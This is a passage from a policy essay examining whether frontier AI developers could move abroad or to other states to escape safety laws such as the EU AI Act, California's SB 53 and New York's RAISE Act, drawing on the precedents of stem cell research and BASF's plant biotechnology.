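Wesseler and colleagues suspected that the EU's strict crop rules had also discouraged research in other fields. They cited a survey of CRISPR patents in which the EU accounted for only 4.8% of agricultural patent families (groups of patents covering the same invention). But its share of medical families was even lower, at 3.1%, although the GM crop approval process does not apply to medicines. Europe's weak position in CRISPR patents therefore probably has other causes too, such as research funding or investment.

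### The new EU rules on gene-edited plants

The breeders who expected the EU to relax the law were right, though it took longer than they hoped. The European Commission proposed new rules for gene-edited plants in July 2023, and the European Parliament and the national governments adopted them on 17 June 2026. The rules entered into force a month later but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, gene-edited plants remain subject to the GM crop laws.

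The new law divides the plants into two categories. Category 1 plants are equivalent to plants that could arise naturally or through conventional breeding. The European Commission's *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* states that they are exempt from the GM requirements once the authorities have verified this equivalence. Category 2 plants stay under the existing rules, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). A crop like Amflora, which contained a bacterial gene, would still need full approval.

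Developers of older kinds of GM crops have therefore gained little so far. Morrison (2026) reported in *Could gene editing open the door to broader GMO acceptance in Europe?* that Bayer still considered slow approvals a major barrier. The company hoped that getting used to gene-edited crops would make Europeans less hostile to GM ones.

The German seed company KWS kept using gene editing while the strict rules applied. Its head of research, Thomas Ehrhardt, said in *Genome editing* (2026), an article from the company's staff magazine, that the technique had long been part of everyday research there. KWS used it to study genes in crops such as sugar beet, cereals and potatoes. When it began to expect a change in the law, it also started investing in edited plants that it could eventually sell.

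KWS is testing one of these, an oilseed rape that better tolerates the cabbage stem flea beetle, in field trials in England, outside the EU. Ehrhardt did not say why KWS chose England, and the trials do not show that it has moved the laboratory research behind the plant. He said the new law gave the company "planning security", although KWS cannot submit its first applications for category 1 plants until July 2028, ten years after the court's ruling.

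## Whether moving away escapes the rule

A developer escapes a rule by moving only if the move removes whatever made the rule apply. A rule may apply because of how the work is funded, where the work is done, where the product is sold or used, or some fact about the developer. Stem cell scientists and BASF faced different kinds of rules, so moving had different effects for them.

### Four things a rule can attach to

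The 2001 limit applied only to federal money. Scientists who moved to Britain escaped it, but so did scientists who found a donor and set up a second laboratory nearby. Once Proposition 71 money became available, scientists in California could also apply to the state. Moving abroad gave scientists no more freedom from the limit than a private grant did, and it usually meant giving up NIH money for their other research. A similar rule for AI might stop universities from spending federal grants on certain models, but it would hardly affect leading AI companies, which pay for their own training.

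State laws on embryo research applied to scientists working in the state. A scientist could not avoid these laws by finding new funding, but could avoid them entirely by moving to a state without one. Britain's licensing system likewise applied to research done in Britain, so Pedersen became subject to it by moving to Cambridge.

The EU's crop rules apply to growing and selling GM crops in the EU, wherever a company does its research. BASF could study GM crops in its Berlin laboratory without permission to sell them, and moving to Raleigh would not have removed the need for permission to sell a GM potato to German farmers. Pioneer, an American company, also needed EU approval for its maize and was still waiting for a decision twelve years after applying. A company can escape this kind of rule only by giving up customers in the market it covers. BASF gave up selling GM crops to European farmers,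 and its move brought it closer to farmers in countries that had already approved its crops.

A rule can also follow a developer that moves abroad. The United States, for example, taxes its citizens even when they live in other countries. An AI law could similarly cover any company that has trained a model above a certain size. The company would still be legally covered after moving, but the government could collect a fine only if the company had something within its reach, such as an office, a bank account or paying customers. Neither biotechnology case involved a rule of this kind.

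### What the current AI laws attach to

Under Article 2, the EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. An American developer with European customers therefore has the same duties as Mistral in France.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes those duties. Developers of models trained with at least 10²³ operations must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. At 10²⁵, they must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The European AI Office can apply these extra duties to a smaller model if it considers the model dangerous enough. The Act scheduled the duties to start in August 2025 and allowed the Commission, from August 2026, to fine developers who neglect them.

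California's SB 53 applies mainly to developers. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". That definition does not require the training, the company's offices or its customers to be in California. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

Some of SB 53's duties apply even to models a developer never sells. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. A company also can't avoid the $500 million revenue threshold by putting its model business in a foreign subsidiary, because the law combines the revenue of affiliated companies.

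A developer might escape SB 53 without moving by keeping its training just below 10²⁶ operations, a risk that critics of the law have raised, according to Brookings. The law makes this somewhat harder by counting any later fine-tuning towards the total. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above California's threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen more between the two thresholds. Developers seldom publish how much computation they use in training, so the true numbers are probably higher.

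It is unclear how far California can enforce SB 53 against a company elsewhere. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* suggests that SB 53 may apply outside the state. But California courts generally presume that a state law does not cover conduct entirely outside California unless the legislature made clear that it should. The Dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine of US constitutional law, also limits how far a state can burden commerce elsewhere.

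New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines developers in the same way but applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggested that this geographical limit could help the law survive a constitutional challenge. A developer could escape RAISE by keeping both its work and its models out of New York, but having its offices in California would not be enough if New Yorkers used its models.

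New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Most of its duties match those in California's law, but developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and the maximum penalty is higher, at $3 million for repeated violations.

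Under RAISE, a large developer must also file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the regulator's costs before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statement covers matters such as who owns the company, where its offices are and whom to contact. The company does not have to prove that its model is safe, even though the requirement sounds like a licence.

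A developer that moved to escape one of these laws might face a similar one where it settled. CSIS found that the American state laws and the EU's rules had converged on published safety plans, risk assessments and measures to reduce risks. It said this was mainly because the same experts, companies and campaigners had worked on several of the laws at once.

Developers could also escape state laws without moving if Congress overrode those laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that two House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, proposed in June 2026 to override state AI laws for three years. After the November elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought a federal standard was possible.

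### Rules that require proof of safety

Of the two biotechnology rules, only the EU's crop approval system is an affirmative safety rule. Unlike the stem cell limit, it let companies submit evidence and seek permission instead of leaving or stopping. BASF did this and eventually won approval for Amflora.

The EU and American AI laws described above require developers to assess risks, and in some cases to publish the results, but do not make them wait for official approval. China's rules come closer to prior approval. Brookings reported that they require developers to register algorithms and include security assessments for models that could mobilise public opinion. Those assessments reflect the state's interest in controlling AI and are not mainly about the catastrophic risks that concern advocates of strict rules elsewhere.

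American politicians have considered stronger rules. An April 2024 draft of SB 1047, reproduced in California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have exempted developers from some duties for models that qualified for a "limited duty exemption" (called a "positive safety determination" in an earlier version). For any other model, the developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to certify the company's compliance each year under penalty of perjury. After the governor vetoed the final bill, SB 53's drafters left out many of its stricter requirements, including some that applied before training, as the law firm ZwillGen noted.

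SB 1047 would also have regulated the operators of large computing clusters. According to CSIS, they would have had to know who their customers were and exercise some control over the models trained on their machines. Such a rule could affect a developer who moved abroad but still rented chips in the regulated territory.

In 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities, the White House briefly considered reviewing the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, described a process under which companies would release models "after they've been proven safe". The White House's June order only set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models.

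In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The power to block models would be an affirmative safety rule only if developers bore the burden of proof.

### An example of a developer leaving California

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its staff work in San Francisco, it trains its models in rented data centres in Texas, and it has customers in California, New York and the EU. It then moves all its staff to Toronto but keeps its data centres and customers. The table compares its position under the three current laws and two hypothetical federal rules that require proof of safety.

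| Rule | What the company sheds by moving its staff | How it could shed the rest |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Nothing | Stop offering its models in the EU |
| SB 53: safety plan, reports and incident notices | Nothing on the wording, though enforcement could become harder | Fall below the revenue threshold for the stricter duties, or give up training frontier models |
| SB 53: whistleblower protections | Probably its duties towards staff who now work in Canada | Keep no staff in California |
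| RAISE, from January 2027 | Nothing | Keep its models and the work on them out of New York |
| Imaginary rule: proof of safety before sale in the US | Nothing | Give up American customers |
| Imaginary rule: proof of safety before training in the US | Nothing while it trains in Texas | Train in another country |

A company that moves away would most clearly escape SB 53's whistleblower protections. These are in California's Labor Code, and a state's employment laws mainly protect people who work there. An employee in Toronto might still try to use them, because SB 53 lets employees seek a court order in any county where the company does business. RAISE contains no whistleblower protections.

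SB 53's publication duties are harder to judge. The company still fits the definition of a large frontier developer, and its customers in California give the state a reason to regulate it. California would have a good case for requiring a report on a model the company sells there, but a weaker one for requiring summaries of how engineers in Toronto use a model that nobody else can access.

Moving its entire staff would therefore free the company from one group of duties and perhaps weaken another. The company would also have to follow Canadian law.

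### Why companies may follow one market's rules everywhere

Strict rules can affect companies and customers outside the territory that adopted them. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California Effect" in 1995, after other American states had followed California's stricter limits on car emissions. Other governments may copy the rule, or companies may find it cheaper to sell one compliant product everywhere. For instance, California requires warnings on products that contain certain chemicals linked to cancer, and manufacturers often put the same label on products they sell in other states.

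The legal scholar Anu Bradford described the conditions for this second kind of influence in her 2020 book *The Brussels Effect*. Josephson, in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applied her five conditions to AI:

- The market must be large compared with the alternatives, so that leaving it would cost companies more than complying.
- The government must have the expertise and resources to detect violations and punish them.
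- It must want strict rules, which usually requires public support.
- Companies must be unable to escape by moving whatever the rule covers. Bradford called such targets "inelastic". Ships are the opposite, because an owner can register one in a country with weaker rules.
- Making separate versions for different markets must be impossible or more expensive than making one compliant version. A merger is an extreme example, since two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another.

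The EU's crop rules met most of these conditions. Europe was a large market with strict rules, and European farmland cannot be moved abroad to avoid them. But seed companies can easily sell different crops in different places. BASF and Monsanto could offer drought-tolerant maize to American farmers without offering it in Europe, so the EU's rules did not make BASF apply European standards to its American business.

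Whether an AI company would make separate versions of a model depends on when in development the rules require changes. Josephson took this point from Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, who studied the likely effects of the AI Act abroad. Training is expensive, so a rule that affects training data or methods gives a company good reason to train one compliant model for everyone. If a company can comply by adding a filter to a finished model, it can limit the filter to places where the law requires it.

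Josephson estimated how likely three kinds of Californian AI law were to affect companies' products outside the state. He gave about an 80% chance to safety requirements on models trained on Californians' personal data. Developers could hardly remove all of that data, wherever they trained their models, because people seldom say which state they live in when they post online. He gave the same estimate for a law like the EU's AI Act, partly because the European and Californian rules would reinforce each other.

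He gave only about 20% for safety requirements on models trained with more than a set amount of compute. He found no public demand for such a law. He also thought a company could avoid the requirements by saving a partly trained copy of its model and selling that version in California. That version would be less capable, but the company would not have to train a second model from scratch.

These were one writer's judgements, and the first reason for his low estimate is out of date because California passed SB 53, which uses a compute threshold, three years later. His second reason also applies less to SB 53 than to the law he imagined, because SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish safety plans and reports, which everyone can read on the companies' websites. Brookings expected SB 53 to become a national standard in practice, because most large AI companies operate in California and are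 unlikely to follow different safety practices in different states.

### Training elsewhere or giving up a market

This reasoning applies less well to rules on training, because Bradford's argument depends on a government's power to keep a product out of its market, and a company can train a model without selling it anywhere. Josephson thought companies could easily evade a rule that applied only to models built or trained in California. OpenAI could move its office if that cost less than complying, and Google and Meta already had offices elsewhere. In 2022 Google listed no data centres in California but had two just across the border in Nevada.

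A national rule would be harder to escape than a Californian one, given the obstacles Redwood Research described. But if a company managed to train its model abroad, a rule that covered only domestic training would not stop it from selling the model to its customers at home. BASF could not do the same with GM crops in Europe.

A rule on sales is harder to escape by moving abroad, but it may apply too late. Thieves could steal a model before its release, or a developer could lose control of it during internal use. Advocates who worry most about these dangers have reason to want rules on training, even though those are easier to escape.

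Companies can also respond to a rule on sales by leaving the market. BASF lost relatively little by doing so because it had hardly begun selling GM crops in Europe and gave up mainly future profits. An AI company with millions of paying customers in a country would lose revenue as soon as it left. It might still leave if proving that its model was safe would take years or if, as Encina argued about SB 1047, no developer could honestly give the required assurance. It could also keep selling its older models there and withhold only the newest.

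A government could combine the two approaches by barring any model trained without certain safeguards, wherever it was trained. Josephson thought developers could not escape such a rule just by moving. But to enforce it, the regulator would have to find out what had happened in a foreign data centre. Bradford observed that the EU finds it much easier to keep a product out than to police conduct abroad. European scientists can judge a new crop partly by testing the plant, but tests on a finished AI model cannot show how well its developer guarded it during training.

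## Whether frontier AI has the traits that made biotechnology movable

A developer that would gain from moving abroad must also be able to move. Roger Pedersen needed a post, a laboratory and about £1 million, and he found all three in Cambridge. BASF needed laboratories and greenhouses outside Europe, and it already had some in North Carolina. But most American stem cell scientists stayed, and BASF kept two of its main laboratories where they were, so there were also reasons to stay.

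Seven traits seem to have affected whether biotechnology research moved abroad: how much had to move, who paid, whether an equipped site was already available elsewhere, where the customers were, how much the work depended on nearby colleagues, whether researchers could switch to permitted work at home, and whether the government could stop them from leaving. The table compares both biotechnology cases with a frontier AI developer based in the United States.

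| Trait | Stem cell laboratory after 2001 | BASF's plant biotechnology in 2012 | American frontier AI developer in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to move | A few people and some cell cultures | Some of about 840 jobs, laboratories, greenhouses | Up to several thousand people, and the use of data centres worth tens of billions of dollars |
| Who pays | Mainly government | The company | Investors and customers |
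| Equipped destination | Yes, in Britain and elsewhere | Yes, the company's own site | Very little spare capacity, though companies plan large sites |
| Customers | Hardly any yet | Mostly farmers outside Europe | Worldwide, and easy to serve from a distance |
| Need for nearby colleagues | High | High enough to keep Berlin and Ghent | High |
| Permitted work at home | Approved cell lines, other kinds of stem cell | Laboratory research, crops for other markets | Existing or smaller models, depending on the rule |
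| Government power to block a move | Not used | Not used | Extensive |

### What would have to move

A stem cell laboratory was small, and its main material was easy to transport. Levine explained that human embryonic stem cells are fairly easy to isolate and keep growing outside the body, whereas blood-forming stem cells from bone marrow are rare and hard to grow. BASF had more to move, and spent $33 million on new laboratories, greenhouses and offices in North Carolina.

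A frontier AI company employs more people than BASF's plant biotechnology business did. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year (Fortune, 2026). Estimates for Anthropic differ. *Anthropic*, Palazzolo's organisation chart for the news site The Information, gave around 3,000 in May, while *How many employees does Anthropic have?*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, gave 4,747 in June. Revelio's figure for 2023 was also higher, at about twice Palazzolo's, so Revelio may count employees more broadly.

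These totals include all employees. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs were the largest category of openings at both companies, so the research teams must be much smaller. A company trying to move its research might need to persuade hundreds of people to relocate, or perhaps a couple of thousand.

The computers are a much bigger obstacle. An AI data centre's size is usually measured in power, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear power plant. Epoch AI estimates in its *Methodology* that a data centre costs $38 billion for each gigawatt its computing equipment can draw, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to land, buildings and power connections. In late November 2026 the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, had about 1.25 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. At the same rate it would have cost about $47 billion,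 more than a thousand times what BASF spent in North Carolina.

About two-thirds of that money goes on equipment that a company could in principle ship abroad, but the equipment can only run in a building with enough power and cooling.

### Who pays

American stem cell scientists depended on federal funding, so those who emigrated had to find another public funder. BASF paid for its own research on both sides of the Atlantic. AI developers also pay for their own research, and they can take their money abroad if their investors agree.

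Frontier AI development costs so much that foreign governments would struggle to attract a developer with grants. Britain's Medical Research Council could replace Pedersen's American funding, but hardly any public body could replace the funding of OpenAI, which has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is more than a thousand times what the NIH spent each year on human embryonic stem cell research in the mid-2000s.

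Private money can also make it harder for a company to move. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the company's stock market filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. But it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on compute. If those contracts are for particular American data centres, a company that left might have to pay for computers it no longer used. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year, which a landlord would want to recover. Anthropic has also applied to list its shares on Nasdaq (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), which would give it many more American shareholders to persuade before moving.

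### Whether another country is ready

Pedersen and BASF both had somewhere to move their research, but an AI developer leaving the United States would find far less computing power abroad. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimated in *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that the United States had about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the European Union less than 5%. Together, all the major AI data centres that companies have reported in Europe appear to have less computing power than a single site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

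Researchers often measure compute by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. Stanford HAI (2026) put the world total at 17.1 million. A 5 per cent share for the European Union would be about 860,000, while Anthropic alone was using around 1.2 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's middle estimate. These figures are rough and come from different sources, but they suggest that Anthropic was using more compute than all the AI chips in the European Union could provide.

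The five largest data centers in Epoch AI's database are all American. The database covers only about 46% of the world's AI compute and consists mostly of American sites, so it could be missing some large ones abroad. But it would have to be missing several very large ones for most of the top five to be outside the United States, and the cooling equipment at such sites is visible in satellite images.

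### Customers and colleagues

BASF moved its headquarters closer to the farmers who were likely to buy its crops. AI companies have less reason to move closer to their customers. OpenAI's users, around a billion of them, are spread across the world, and a data centre can serve them from almost anywhere. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculated that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York and four times as long to reach Tokyo. A model needs about ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer, so nobody would notice the difference.

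A developer could therefore move its computers abroad and serve customers at home just as well, but it would still have to follow any home-country rules on sales.

Researchers find it harder to do without colleagues. The stem cell scientists in Levine's study named collaborators as their most important reason for choosing where to work, and BASF kept its laboratories near the universities of Berlin and Ghent. In AI, OpenAI and Anthropic both have their main offices in San Francisco, where OpenAI occupies more than a million square feet.

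A company has one advantage over a university scientist in moving abroad, because it can offer to move the whole team. Groups of AI researchers sometimes leave together. All seven of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020, but they set up their new company in the same city. Some researchers who would follow their colleagues to a new company nearby would refuse to move overseas, and local rivals would readily hire them.

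### Permitted work at home, and the power to block a move

Fred Gage could cut back his work on human embryonic stem cells and carry on with other projects. Gene-editing companies in Europe could keep using the technique to study plants. An AI company's alternatives would depend on the rule. If the rule restricted only the training of larger models, the company could sell its existing models, train smaller ones and build products. It could keep using its data centres to serve customers, which already took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and rent out the rest to other businesses. According to Epoch AI, the five leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

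But a company that stopped improving its models could lose its customers to one that didn't. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic, in its filing, presents the use of AI to speed up AI development as central to its business and says it would otherwise fall behind its rivals. Gage took no comparable risk when he switched projects. Work on older models is therefore a good substitute only if the rule binds all the main competitors.

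Neither the United States nor Germany tried to stop the biotechnology researchers who left. The American government could use its exit controls for AI, as Redwood Research argued, but few other governments could do the same.

### Why AI could be easier to move than biotechnology

A trained model and the code behind it are files that an employee can copy to another continent at almost no cost, while keeping the original. Pedersen was still putting his team together a year after he arrived in Cambridge, but a developer with computers already running abroad could resume work as soon as the copying finished.

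AI researchers also already work apart from their equipment, whereas stem cell biologists have to be in the same room as their cells at least some of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. A researcher in San Francisco can start an experiment in Texas, and could do the same from Toronto.

A company that uses sites in several countries could place its next training run in whichever has the most convenient rules, without moving employees or chips across a border. BASF did something similar, more slowly, when it began a maize project in North Carolina that built on its soybean research in Limburgerhof. Outsiders could see BASF's greenhouses, but few people outside an AI company would know where it had trained a model unless it told them.

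An AI developer might not have to move much of its computing abroad to avoid a rule. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments, and only a minority for the final training of the models it released. If a rule covered only large training runs carried out in the United States, a developer could keep its experiments there and do the final run elsewhere.

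Some foreign data centres are already big enough to train a leading model of 2025. Training Grok 4, one of that year's leading models, used the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is also equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s. American developers would be unlikely to rent from Huawei, but they could do the same training at a site of that size in a friendlier country.

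Training runs keep growing. On recent trends, Epoch AI expected the largest run two years after its forecast to need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than the roughly 1.5 million at the Colossus 2 data center. Developers could split a run between several sites. Epoch AI was far from certain, but thought most would probably avoid this for a while because connecting distant sites adds more things that can go wrong.

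### Why AI could be harder to move

A developer that couldn't rent enough computers abroad would have to wait for somebody to build a data centre. Phillips-Robins and his colleagues estimated that, once a large data centre has its permits and a source of power, getting the first chips running takes 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. A site then needs about another year to reach full capacity.

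Individual projects vary widely around these estimates. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, which will cost about $32 billion, had its first section running after 13 months. SpaceXAI aimed to reach a gigawatt at Colossus 2 within 12 months, according to Quartz (2026). By contrast, the American company Colt took six years after buying the land to open a much smaller site in Mumbai.

Competitors would keep building in the meantime. Since mid-2024 the record for the most powerful AI data centre has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, the record would grow about fivefold in the 24 months that an American project takes and about eighteenfold in the 42 months that a German one takes. Pedersen could get through a slow year, but an AI company that had to pause for two or three years would probably no longer be at the frontier.

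Electricity limits how much of the industry could move to any one country. Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of the power the United States generates, but about half of what France generates and 90% of what Britain does. A single company would be easier to accommodate. OpenAI's computers needed about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which a large European country could supply if it could connect them to the grid.

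AI companies that rent computers abroad often still rent them from American companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The Recursive, a European technology news site, put the American share of Europe's cloud market at around 70%. It reported that Austria had urged the European Union to try to attract Anthropic. It also pointed out that a company could move its offices, staff and legal headquarters to Europe and still depend on American suppliers.

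A developer may prefer strict, predictable rules to looser ones that a government might soon change. Supporters of the Austrian idea presented Europe's stable laws, including the AI Act, as an attraction for a company in dispute with the American government. Pedersen made a similar choice when he moved to Britain, where the licensing system was strict but settled.

### Building the next data centre abroad

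Most of these obstacles apply to a company moving what it already has. They matter much less to a company choosing where to put its next data centre, since it has to build that somewhere anyway.

Most of the compute that will exist in a few years has not been built yet. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, predicts that AI data centres worldwide will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031. If so, more than nine-tenths of the 2031 capacity was still to be built at the start of 2026. Companies also replace the chips and servers in existing sites every three to six years. A developer could therefore have most of its compute in another country within about five years by installing new and replacement machines there, without moving any it already has.

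Companies and governments have announced many large sites outside the United States. Europe 2031 lists projects of a gigawatt or more in these countries:

| Country | Announced capacity of the listed projects |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 GW |
| India | 5 GW |
| South Korea | 4 GW |
| Canada | 3.6 GW |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 GW |
| Brazil | 2.5 GW |

It expects Europe to reach almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, over a third of it in France, but the United States would still have a little under 70% of the world's AI compute. China would have about 15% and everyone else about 16%. That 16% would be about 60 gigawatts, twice what the whole world had at the start of 2026. A developer looking to move in 2031 could therefore have far more choice of places with the necessary compute than it has now.

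Many of these plans may never be carried out. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its programme for very large AI computing sites. A year later nobody had begun construction, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. War has made building in the Gulf more dangerous and more expensive. Iran's military threatened OpenAI's planned site in the Emirates, and by one estimate the price of war-damage insurance rose nineteenfold.

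The study for Carnegie also gives some idea of what would persuade companies to build elsewhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. A site in the United States was worth about $10 billion and ranked second, 3.5% behind one in the Emirates. Opening a year late cost it $543 million, a bigger loss than if electricity prices doubled. With that delay, the United States fell to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, India and Canada. A long war in the Gulf would lower an Emirati site's value enough to put it sixth.

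These estimates come from a model built mainly on public data, but they suggest that the leading countries are close enough for a change in policy to alter their ranking. They also suggest that governments would find it hard to compete on cost, because chips and other computing equipment make up most of the expense and cost about the same everywhere. Cheap land or labour therefore makes little difference, and a subsidy would have to be very large to matter.

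An AI safety rule would not usually delay the opening of a data centre. A rule about selling models would give a company no reason to build abroad, since it would apply wherever the company had trained them. A rule that required approval before training might give it a reason, because new chips could sit idle until the regulator approved the training. But the owner could use them for other work or rent them out in the meantime, so the loss should be well below the $543 million that Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculated for a site that earned nothing.

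Companies are planning to build data centres abroad for reasons that have little to do with safety rules, such as the supply of power, local investment and governments that want AI computers on their own soil. If the United States adopted strict rules in 2028, some people would point to new data centres in Abu Dhabi or Ontario as evidence that the rules had driven companies away. BASF's site near Raleigh shows how that conclusion could be wrong, because the company was doing plant biotechnology there long before the announcement that made the site famous.

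The new sites might make it easier for AI companies to move later. BASF could move its headquarters quickly in 2012 because it had spent years building up a base in North Carolina for ordinary business reasons. AI companies that now build in several countries would have the same option, even if they weren't thinking of regulation when they built.

However, a company can build a data centre abroad without moving its research team there. Once built, the data centre needs technicians more than scientists. A country might lose the training runs but keep the people who design them, along with their salaries, their taxes and much of its own ability to question them.

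### Moving to another American state

A company can leave California much more easily than it can leave the United States. The five largest AI data centres are in Tennessee, Indiana, Texas, Ohio and Georgia, and Texas has more of the sites in Epoch AI's database than any other state. A San Francisco company that trains its models in Texas would only have to move its staff and offices to leave California.

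States also compete for the data centres themselves. Phillips-Robins and colleagues based their American estimate of 24 months on places with favourable rules, such as Texas, rather than on California. They calculated that a typical 100-megawatt site would lose $338 million of its value without state tax incentives. Neither exit controls nor immigration rules apply at a state border.

Stem cell research followed a similar pattern. Levine noted that most policy analysts had thought scientists were unlikely to move to Britain in large numbers, but that California looked much more attractive because of its promised billions, strong biotechnology industry and mild climate. He also found in his survey that American stem cell scientists were more likely than other biomedical researchers to have received job offers from California.

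OpenAI was taking more office space in San Francisco in 2026, although its researchers could have worked almost anywhere with an internet connection. AI companies have moved their computers to states with available electricity but kept many of their staff in San Francisco, near other AI researchers. A California rule would have to be quite burdensome to outweigh whatever keeps them there.

### Which traits matter most

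Being easy to move does not seem to have been enough to make anyone leave. Stem cell laboratories were far cheaper to move than any data centre, and most of them stayed. A developer can copy a model for almost nothing, so it could move part of its work, but that is little evidence of whether it would want to.

Having an equipped place to move to looks more important. Pedersen and BASF both had one, and this is the trait on which American AI developers currently differ most from them. It is also the trait most likely to change by the early 2030s. Nearby colleagues and other worthwhile work that the rules allowed at home, which gave people a reason to stay, come next in importance. Colleagues probably keep AI researchers in place about as well as they kept biologists. Permitted work may do so less well, because an AI company that falls behind can lose its business.

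The government's power to block a move could outweigh all of these factors if an entire company tried to leave the United States. Biotechnology provides no evidence about this, since neither government tried to block a move. The argument rests on American law and on predictions about what a president would do. The power to block a move would also be much less useful against a company that builds its next site abroad.

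Two cases are too few to establish a ranking of seven traits. The stem cell laboratories and BASF differed in several traits at once, so many other rankings would fit what happened equally well. People also remember these two cases because somebody left. The American rules on recombinant DNA were strict too, but few people cite them in this debate, perhaps because the researchers stayed and continued their work.

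Even companies with much the same traits can make different choices, as Bayer and BASF did under the same European rules.

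## What AI companies have done when rules tightened

AI companies have talked about leaving various jurisdictions since 2023, but as of December 2026 no frontier developer was known to have moved its research out of one because of an AI safety rule. Companies have withheld products, lobbied, sued and sometimes asked for stricter rules. Most of the rules they faced were mild, so the fact that they stayed is weak evidence of what they would do under a strict one.

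### OpenAI, Mistral and the EU's AI Act

In May 2023, while the EU was still drafting its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in London that the company could "cease operating" in the EU. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that Altman said OpenAI would try to comply and would stop operating there only if it couldn't. He was worried that the draft might have put ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the law's "high risk" category, which carried extra safety requirements.

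The next day Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, accused Altman of attempted blackmail (Malay Mail, 2023). The day after that, Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had "no plans to leave" (DW, 2023). The draft had not changed in the meantime, but Altman had heard that the EU would soften it.

Even if OpenAI had carried out the threat, Europe would have lost a product but little or no research, because OpenAI was based in San Francisco. The company would have given up European users, much as BASF gave up European farmers.

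A month later, more than 150 European executives warned that the version of the Act adopted by the European Parliament could lead innovative companies to move abroad and investors to withdraw their money (*Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission*, 2023). The signatories included the heads of Siemens and Renault (Fortune, 2023). They objected to regulating general-purpose models heavily regardless of how people used them, but wrote that the EU must enforce safety testing before new models come out.

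All three founders of Mistral, the French AI developer, signed the letter. Mistral is a good test of the letter's forecast because it was building the kind of model the Act would cover. Three years later it was still a French company, and it was reportedly discussing a $3.5 billion investment that would value it at $23.2 billion, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026).

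The executives may still have been right. The final Act kept its heaviest duties for the largest models, so the version they criticised never took effect. Mistral's models also lag behind American ones, and Nolan lists regulation, energy costs and a shortage of capital among the things that have held back European data centres. Rules could have slowed the industry's growth in Europe without making anyone leave.

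### Models withheld from European users

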